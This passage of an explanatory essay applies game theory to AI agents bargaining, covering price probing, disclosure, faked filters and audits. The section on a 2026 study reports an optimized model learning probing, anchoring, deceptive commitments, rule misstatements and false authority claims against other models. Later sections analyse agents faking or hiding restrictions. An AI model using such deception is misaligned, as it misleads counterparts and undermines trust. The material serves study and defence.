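With prices again running from 0 to 1, the seller loses at least $T_\gamma/12$ at some valuation, whatever algorithm it uses. If the bakery has a daily discount factor of 0.9, $T_\gamma$ is about 10, so the florist's worst-case loss is at least about $83 over the 250 days. If the bakery doesn't discount at all, $T_\gamma$ is 250 and the worst-case loss is at least $2,083. That loss grows in proportion to the number of days, so the florist never benefits from what it learns.

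The proof turns the whole series of prices into one large offer. A buyer who doesn't discount the future cares only about the total, so it picks the pattern of yes and no answers that gives it the best overall deal. The seller can do no better than to repeat, every day, the offer it would make in a single sale and ignore the answers.

Against an impatient buyer, the seller can learn by lowering its price slowly. Amin and colleagues' simplest algorithm starts at the top, cuts the price by a fixed percentage after each refusal and never raises it. For 250 rounds, their formula gives cuts of about 6%. Here is what happens if the slot is worth $60 to the bakery:

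| The bakery's agent | Refusals before the first yes | Price from then on |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 9 | $57.58 |
| Strategic, discount factor 0.5 | 10 | $54.16 |
| Strategic, discount factor 0.9 | 16 | $37.49 |

The more patient agent goes without the slot for seven more mornings to save $20 a day. A florist that assumed the agent refused only prices above its cap would estimate the cap about $20 too low.

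Mohri and Muñoz Medina criticise slow cuts as too cautious. Even against a truthful buyer, any algorithm that only lowers its price until the first yes has regret of at least the order of $\sqrt{T}$. They keep Kleinberg and Leighton's faster search and make lying expensive. After a refusal, the seller repeats the same price for $r$ rounds before it moves on, so a buyer who lies has to miss several purchases. Refusing a price $p$ below the true value $v$ can then pay only if

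$$v - p < \frac{\gamma^r (1+\gamma)}{2(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^r)}.$$

Patience again helps the side that is hiding its limit. With a discount factor of 0.5, ten repetitions are enough to ensure that the bakery's agent lies only about prices within 15 cents of its true limit. With a factor of 0.9, which represents more patience, ten repetitions guarantee nothing, and reducing the margin to about $5 takes 50.

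If the buyer's value changes from round to round, Amin and colleagues have the seller alternate between testing prices and charging whichever earned the most. The tests must be long, partly for statistical reasons and partly because a buyer who lies throughout a long test gives up many good purchases.

Given these results, the florist should treat a yes and a no differently. A completed purchase, like an insistent message that gets through, shows what the filter permitted that day, but an unlabeled refusal shows only what the agent is unwilling to do at present. To learn more about the cap, the florist could rent an agent from the same supplier and test it in private, where nobody has a motive to mislead, although the bakery may have changed its own agent's default settings.

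Learning can make a counterpart exploitable in other settings too. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) looks for algorithms that let bidders learn without being exploited by an auctioneer who plans ahead.

### *Profit is the Red Team*

The formal results assume a counterpart that sets out to find a limit, but language models might also start to probe simply because it is profitable. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) optimized one model to profit from its dealings with another. They report that it learned to use probing, anchoring and deceptive commitments without explicit instruction.

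The opponent was always GPT-5.2, and the targets were six models, including GPT-5.2 itself. In each of four economic games, the researchers ran an automated search that generated variations of the opponent's prompt, played each one against the target and kept those that earned the most. The search ran for five rounds, keeping four prompts per round and generating three variations of each. Its only feedback was the opponent's earnings. The target's prompt and model stayed the same, so the target could not learn to mislead the opponent as a strategic buyer would.

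In ultimatum bargaining, the two players have up to ten turns to agree on how to split 100. Each has a private cost of 30, which it subtracts from its share, so an agreement creates a total surplus of 40 and an even split gives each player 20. If they don't agree, both get 0. The researchers compared the original opponent with the optimized one over 20 episodes each:

| Target | Opponent's surplus, original prompt | Opponent's surplus, optimized prompt | Gain |
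|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 20.50 | 65.00 | 44.50 |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 21.00 | 64.45 | 43.45 |
| **MiniMax-M2.5** | 21.50 | 57.85 | 36.35 |
| **GLM-4.6** | 22.00 | 55.25 | 33.25 |
| **Kimi-K2** | 21.25 | 42.40 | 21.15 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 20.25 | 39.10 | 18.85 |

Whenever the opponent gets more than 40 from an agreement, the target loses money and would have done better to refuse. Five of the targets lost money on average. The opponent averaged only 39.10 against GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2's own average surplus was −13.10. The two averages add up to 26, which is what 13 agreements and 7 failures would produce. GPT-5.2 apparently refused a deal in about a third of the episodes and lost around 20 in each of the others.

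The gains are large, but the confidence intervals printed beside them appear to describe the opponent's surplus after optimization, not the gain, as the paper presents them. For example, the interval beside the gain of 44.50 runs from 65.0 to 65.0.

The optimized opponent also earned more in the other three games. Its gains were 6.00 to 22.90 in a sealed-bid auction, 18.90 to 31.15 in a sale between one buyer and one seller, and 10.25 to 55.50 in a game about funding a shared project.

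The evidence for probing comes from the messages, which Wang and colleagues grouped by similarity and then had a language model label. In the sale game, one group was labeled "Reservation Price Probing". In these messages, the opponent made low offers that it could close at once, asked for the seller's lowest price, and adjusted its next offer. The label was a later interpretation, and the paper does not measure how much of the profit came from this group. Many other messages misstated the rules or claimed some official authority, which could explain much of the gain. The starting prompt also included an instruction to maximize payoffs and a reminder that players need not reveal private information, which at least hinted that the other side's limit was worth knowing.

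None of the comparisons varied a filter. Every target had the same private cost in a given game, and a target that accepted a bad split could have refused it. The experiment therefore shows that a model under pressure to earn more may start asking about limits, but it does not measure how well a model can locate a filter's boundary.

Wang and colleagues also tried to protect the targets. They gave each target model its most damaging episodes, had it condense its mistakes into a short list of rules, and added those rules to its prompt. In ultimatum bargaining against the same optimized opponent, the targets' average surplus ranged from −25.00 to −2.40 without the rules and from 1.55 to 9.30 with them. The targets no longer lost on average, but each still got less than half of the 20 that an even split would have given it. The opponent had not adapted to the rules. The researchers mention preliminary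 evidence that the protected targets hold up in most settings against a newly optimized opponent, though a minority of cases need further rounds of training.

These rules are instructions, which a model can fail to follow. An output filter that blocked any agreement giving the target less than 30 would have prevented every loss in ultimatum bargaining. But an opponent that found this floor could offer 31, which would leave the target a surplus of 1 and the opponent 39. To find out whether models can do this, researchers could give otherwise identical targets different floors and check whether the opponent's final offers change with the floor.

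## Announcing, hiding and faking a filter

Before the florist finds the bakery's filter by testing, the bakery can prove the filter's configuration, keep it secret, or let its agent claim a restriction that may not exist. The best choice for the bakery depends largely on what other agents in the same position can prove.

### Proof exposes those who stay silent

In the delivery game with the afternoon slot, suppose 20 of every 100 bakery agents have a filter against insisting, and the florist's agent insists half the time. Every bakery then gets 2 on average. An agent without the filter can prove it by sending one insistent message about something trivial before booking opens. If the florist's agent then expects it to insist and yields, the bakery gets 4 instead of 2, so the other 80 agents all have a reason to send such a message. If they all do, any agent that doesn't must have the filter.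 The florist's agent insists against it, and its bakery gets 1 instead of 2, even though nobody mentioned the filter.

The free agents gain only if the florist responds to the demonstration by yielding. Two agents that know each other to be free could instead each insist half the time, and the demonstration would then produce no gain. A filter that bars yielding doesn't have this weakness, because a florist that knows about it can only lose by insisting. But it is harder to prove that such a filter exists, because an agent that never yields may be choosing not to.

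Economists call this process unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently described it for sellers. Milgrom's salesman can report or conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them, because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law punishes false advertising. Suppose the goods are equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100, and the buyer pays what she thinks they are worth. If every seller stays silent, she pays $50, so sellers with better goods prove their value. The remaining goods are then worth $25 on average, so sellers with goods above $25 prove theirs too, and the process repeats at lower and lower values. The buyer ends up with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that a seller withholds only very bad news, and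 the seller's best response is to disclose everything.

Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) list two conditions for this result: the seller always has the information and the buyer knows he has it, and disclosure costs nothing. It also helps if the buyer knows what the seller wants her to believe. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021), full disclosure is the only equilibrium when the buyer knows the seller's motives, but when she doesn't, he can get away with disclosing only sufficiently favourable information. A florist may have the same difficulty, because a bakery that won't discuss its settings could be hiding either that its agent can't insist or that it can rent out the florist's trolley.

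Being able to prove its configuration can even leave an agent worse off. Suppose the florist is selling the slot, each bakery's price cap equals what the slot is worth to it, and caps range evenly from $0 to $100. If no bakery can prove its cap, the florist asks $50, and a bakery gains $12.50 on average. If every bakery can, the florist may treat silence as a sign of a $100 cap and ask for $100. A bakery with a lower cap can then buy only by proving its cap, and it pays that full amount, so it neither gains nor loses. In a milder equilibrium, the florist still asks silent bakeries for $50. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies games like this one, in which the informed side does not benefit from being known, and finds that in some equilibria that side does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

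### When some agents have nothing to show

Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unravelling can stop if some sellers have no evidence. Suppose each seller has a 50% chance of being able to prove what the goods are worth. Let $t$ be the price after silence. The silent sellers are those without evidence, whose goods are worth $50 on average, and those with evidence that their goods are worth less than $t$. The price has to equal the average value of what they sell:

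$$t = \frac{0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times \frac{t}{100} \times \frac{t}{2}}{0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{t}{100}}, \qquad \text{so } t \approx 41.$$

A seller who could prove that the goods are worth $30 therefore says nothing and gets $41. Lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management use the same kind of average to calculate the price after silence. Jung and Kwon (1988), who extended Dye's model, showed that sellers disclose more as buyers become more certain that the sellers have evidence. In this example, if the chance that the seller has evidence rises from 50% to 90%, the price after silence drops to about $24.

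Suppose 24 of the 80 free agents at the loading bay can't give a demonstration, perhaps because their firms let them write only during the booking itself. The silent group then consists of these 24 and the 20 filtered agents. If the silent free agents insist 11 times in 12, half of the silent agents the florist meets will insist, and the florist is again willing to insist only half the time. The filtered bakery gets 2, as it did before anyone could prove anything, while the 56 free bakeries that gave a demonstration each get 4. This equilibrium requires at least 20 silent free agents, a quarter of all free agents. If there are fewer, the florist insists against every silent agent.

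So a restricted agent benefits when unrestricted agents can't prove that they are unrestricted. A supplier that makes this easy for all its customers to prove helps those who bought the unrestricted version and harms the rest.

### Claims that nobody can check

Any agent can write "I am not allowed to go above $60". Suppose the slot is worth $100 to every bakery, 20 of 100 agents really have a $60 cap, and the other 80 could pay the full $100. If the florist believed the claim and asked for $60, the 80 agents without a cap would make it too and save $40 each. All 100 agents therefore make the same claim, and the probability that any one of them has a cap stays at 20%. The florist would earn $60 per agent by asking for $60, since all of them would accept, and an average of $80 per agent by asking for $100, since 80 of them would. It asks for $100 and loses the sale to the 20 agents that told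 the truth. If more than 40% of agents had the cap, $60 would be the better price, and the agents without a cap would profit from claiming one.

A free agent that keeps faking a filter gives up a slot that it could have bought. That often isn't worth it for a single booking, but if other firms are watching, the loss can be an investment in reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, studied an established firm that faces one potential rival after another. If rivals think there is even a small chance that the firm always fights, a firm that would rather not fight may fight anyway to keep later rivals away.

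Suppose that, with the delivery payoffs, a different shop shares the bay with the bakery on each of 250 mornings. The shop moves first, and it has seen how the bakery's agent responded to all the earlier shops. There is a 1% chance that a filter bars the bakery's agent from yielding. If the shop yields, it gets 1 and the bakery gets 4. If the shop insists and the bakery yields, the shop gets 4 and the bakery gets 1. If both insist, both get 0. When the shop insists, a bakery without the filter would therefore do better that morning by yielding, so the shop yields only if it thinks the bakery is at least 75% likely to insist.

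If every shop knew that the bakery was free, every shop would insist and the bakery would get 1 a day. But because the shops see a 1% chance of a filter, a free bakery can answer an insistent shop by insisting too. It gives up 1 today to protect a gain of 3 on each later morning when a shop yields. This incentive weakens only as the end approaches. With $n$ mornings left, a shop yields if it believes the probability of a filter is above $(3/4)^n$. A probability of 1% is enough when at least 17 mornings remain, so the shops yield on the first 234 mornings, and the bakery gets 4 on each of them even though it has no filter. If it ever gives way, though, every later shop knows that it is free. Shops must also be able to see its record, so an agent that uses a new name for each booking can't build this kind of reputation.

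Both sides can play this game. In Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), each bargainer may be a type that never lowers its demand, and flexible bargainers imitate such types. Suppose the two firms are dividing $100, both agents say that a filter bars them from accepting less than $60, and both firms are equally impatient. The claim has a 5% chance of being true for the bakery and 1% for the florist. In equilibrium, a free agent gives in at a random time, and each side looks more likely to have a real filter the longer it holds out. Both must reach certainty at the same moment. The florist starts further behind, so a free florist makes up the gap by sometimes giving in at the very start. If $z_B$ and $z_F$ are the two initial probabilities, the chance of an immediate concession by the florist is

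$$1 - \frac{z_F}{z_B} = 1 - \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 80\%.$$

A free bakery can therefore expect the equivalent of $56 and a free florist only $40, although both most likely have no filter. A small difference in how plausible the restriction sounds can matter more than whether it exists.

### Imitation that misleads a learner

When the florist was searching for a price cap, a patient bakery could lower tomorrow's price by refusing today's. More generally, an agent can behave throughout as if it were another type. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who patrols two conservation areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The poacher loses 1 if caught. For a type-A poacher, a successful attack is worth 3 in the first area and 1/3 in the second. For type B, it is worth 1 in either. Against type A, the ranger's best plan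 is to spend three-quarters of her time in the first area, giving the poacher an average payoff of 0. Against type B, she should divide her time equally. A type-A poacher who always responds as type B would gets the equal division, and an average payoff of 1.

The ranger can counter this by patrolling the first area slightly more than half the time when she seems to face type B. A real type-B poacher then attacks the second area. A type-A poacher who wants to keep up the act has to do the same, but success there is worth little to him, so he does better by being honest. The change barely lowers the ranger's payoff against type B. If both types are equally likely, it raises her average payoff from 0 to about 0.25.

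Without such a defence, learning may be useless. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019), Gan, Guo and colleagues prove that in a broad class of security games, one of the attacker's best lies always leads the defender to the plan that protects her best in the worst case, which she could have worked out without learning anything about the attacker. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) treats the choice of which payoffs to fake as an optimisation problem.

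Imitation can also help the learner. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower acts as if he preferred mutual cooperation. This reassures the leader enough to cooperate, and both do better than if both had defected. An agent that pretended to have a filter against encroaching on the other half of the loading bay could have the same effect, as long as it kept up the pretence.

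A real filter limits which types an agent can imitate. A bakery agent with no filter can pass for one that can't insist by never insisting, or for one that can't yield by never yielding. But an agent that can't insist can't pass for one that always insists. Pretending to have a filter should therefore be more common than pretending not to have one.

### Hiding a filter by refusing more

An agent that declines only the questions its filter blocks reveals what the filter blocks. It can avoid this by refusing every question on the subject. If the bakery's agent has a filter that blocks one of ten kinds of question about deliveries, and it declines all ten, the florist can't tell which kind the filter blocks. But the agent also withholds nine kinds of answer that the filter would have allowed.

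Hiding whether there is a filter at all costs more, because free agents have to help. In the earlier example, filtered agents refused to state their final position 95% of the time and free agents 10% of the time. Free agents would also have to refuse 95% of the time for a refusal not to reveal whether an agent has a filter. If answering is worth $5 to a free bakery, the extra refusals cost it an average of $4.25 per question, or $340 per question across 80 free bakeries. To outweigh that loss, the 20 filtered bakeries would need to gain an average of more than $17 each per question from the secrecy.

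Partial hiding can be much cheaper. In the delivery game, the florist can keep yielding as long as it thinks a filter is at most 50% likely. If its initial estimate is 20%, one refusal keeps the estimate within that limit when free agents refuse about 24% of the time, which costs each free bakery about 69 cents per question. But the same free agents would have to refuse every time the florist asks, because if each one decided at random every time, a second refusal would raise the estimate to 80%.

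One bakery can't arrange this alone, since the florist's estimate depends on how other firms' unrestricted agents behave. A supplier could do it by training all its models to decline the same questions. Customers with no restrictions of their own would then have agents that decline questions only to protect the restricted customers, and they might move to a supplier whose agents answer.

### When to give up the secret

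An agent wrongly believed to be filtered has a hidden ability, which it usually reveals the first time it uses it. Its side must therefore decide when using it would help most. Kulkarni and Fu study this problem in games where one player tries to reach a goal and the other tries to prevent it. In their simplest example, the opponent repeatedly chooses between two paths, one of which leads to a place where the first player can win with a hidden move. If she uses the move anywhere else, the opponent learns of it and always avoids the path to that place. If she waits, both paths look safe to him, and he eventually takes the one that lets her win.

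This works only if the opponent chooses at random among the moves that look safe. Any move that is safe against the hidden ability also looks safe to someone who doesn't know about it, so a lucky opponent could choose correctly every time. Kulkarni and Fu prove that hiding a move therefore never helps a player who needs a guarantee against every possible choice. Hiding can help a player who only needs to win with probability one. In their capture-the-flag game on a five-by-five grid, the attacker has a hidden ability to jump over walls and cut through fences. If the defender knows about it, the attacker cannot force a win from 255 of 6,388 positions. If the defender doesn't know and chooses at random, the attacker can, with good timing, win with probability one from 237 of those 255.

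Often no player can be sure of winning, but a secret can improve the odds. *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Shi, Han and Fu, 2023) models a small football match in which one player can secretly move two squares down the pitch in a single turn. He starts by playing as his opponent expects, then switches once to a strategy that can use the hidden move. The best time to switch may be when his opponent believes she is certain to score. In one such position, she runs towards the goal and the hidden move gives him a 50% chance of taking the ball.

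The player's change of strategy can reveal his secret move even before he uses it. The opponent in the model keeps a running total of how much better a new strategy explains what she sees than the old one, and she reacts once the total passes a threshold. The secret was worth between 0 and 72 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the starting position. Planning for her delay gained the player up to 47 points more than planning for an opponent who notices the switch at once. Shi and colleagues note that where the secret is worth about 0, the player may as well tell his opponent about it.

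The same reasoning shows where a reputation for restraint is likely to fail. Suppose a free bakery agent has passed for one that can't rent out the florist's trolley. Sharing the trolley brings the bakery 1 a day, which is worth 10 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. An ordinary rental brings 2 and ends the sharing, so the agent leaves the trolley alone. But if a street market comes to town and someone offers 15, it rents the trolley out. A real filter would still block the rental. The florist can't tell the two agents apart from months of good behaviour, so it would need evidence about the filter itself.

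### What could make a configuration credible

A published policy is the simplest evidence of a filter. It gives every counterpart the same statement to rely on, but by itself it proves only that the firm made it. The policy is more credible if the firm could be fined or sued for a false statement, as under the advertising laws in Milgrom's model. Even then, counterparts can't tell from the policy whether the firm installed the filter, how often the filter misses, or whether the settings have changed since. In 2026, developers publish policies on their own safeguards, but these don't cover limits that a customer such as the bakery sets.

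A third-party audit can show that, on the day of the test, an agent did not make the moves the auditor tried to elicit. It can miss rare failures and later changes, and its value as evidence depends heavily on who decides which results to publish. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one test but can then run more in private and reveal only some of the results. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender could gain by picking among them, the sender cannot persuade as well as with the public test alone.

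Suppose an agent with the trolley filter passes an audit 95% of the time and an agent without it passes 10% of the time. A pass in a single public audit raises the florist's estimate from 20% to 70%, which is enough for it to leave the trolley at the bay. If the bakery can order five independent audits and show only the best result, an unfiltered agent has a 41% chance of passing at least one. A pass then raises the estimate only to 38%, and the florist takes the trolley home. An auditor could prevent this by registering every audit in advance and publishing all the results. Outside evaluators already test leading developers' models, but testing a supplier's model doesn't establish how a particular customer has set its filter. It is unclear whether anyone audits such settings for a counterpart's benefit.

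Remote attestation gives evidence of what software a machine is currently running. A chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. If the florist's agent has the fingerprint of a published filter, it can check that the bakery's machine is running exactly that version. Apple has used attestation since 2024 in its Private Cloud Compute service, so that a phone sends data only to servers whose software outsiders can inspect. It is unclear whether any supplier offers attestation to prove an agent's bargaining limits. Even a valid fingerprint wouldn't show that the filter catches every barred message, or that the bakery has no second agent without a filter. The florist would also need to know that the messages it receives come from the machine that passed the check.

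All of these methods may reveal more than a firm wants to show. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn where it is vulnerable to a surprise attack. The country refuses the inspection, and the war happens. A bakery might likewise keep its configuration secret because the file also contains its highest price.

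Their solution is to make disclosure depend on what the other side will do. Each side submits a program that can run the other's program before deciding. The program reveals its side's private information only if the other program would reveal its own in return and then act as agreed, or would join in punishing anyone who cheats. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each also discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability $\varepsilon$. This makes it slightly exploitable. If $u$ is the highest payoff in the game, cheating can gain at most

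$$u\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right),$$

which is about 0.08 for the delivery game's top payoff of 4 and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with ideal versions of these devices, every efficient outcome that gives each side at least what it could get under punishment is an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that each side can verify the other's program. A firm would have to show that the code it shares controls its agent, without exposing the private information in that code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment, where they can read each other's code but report only what both programs have agreed to disclose. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency this requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warned that revealing strategies or source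 code may be impractical, and that different developers' commitments may be incompatible.
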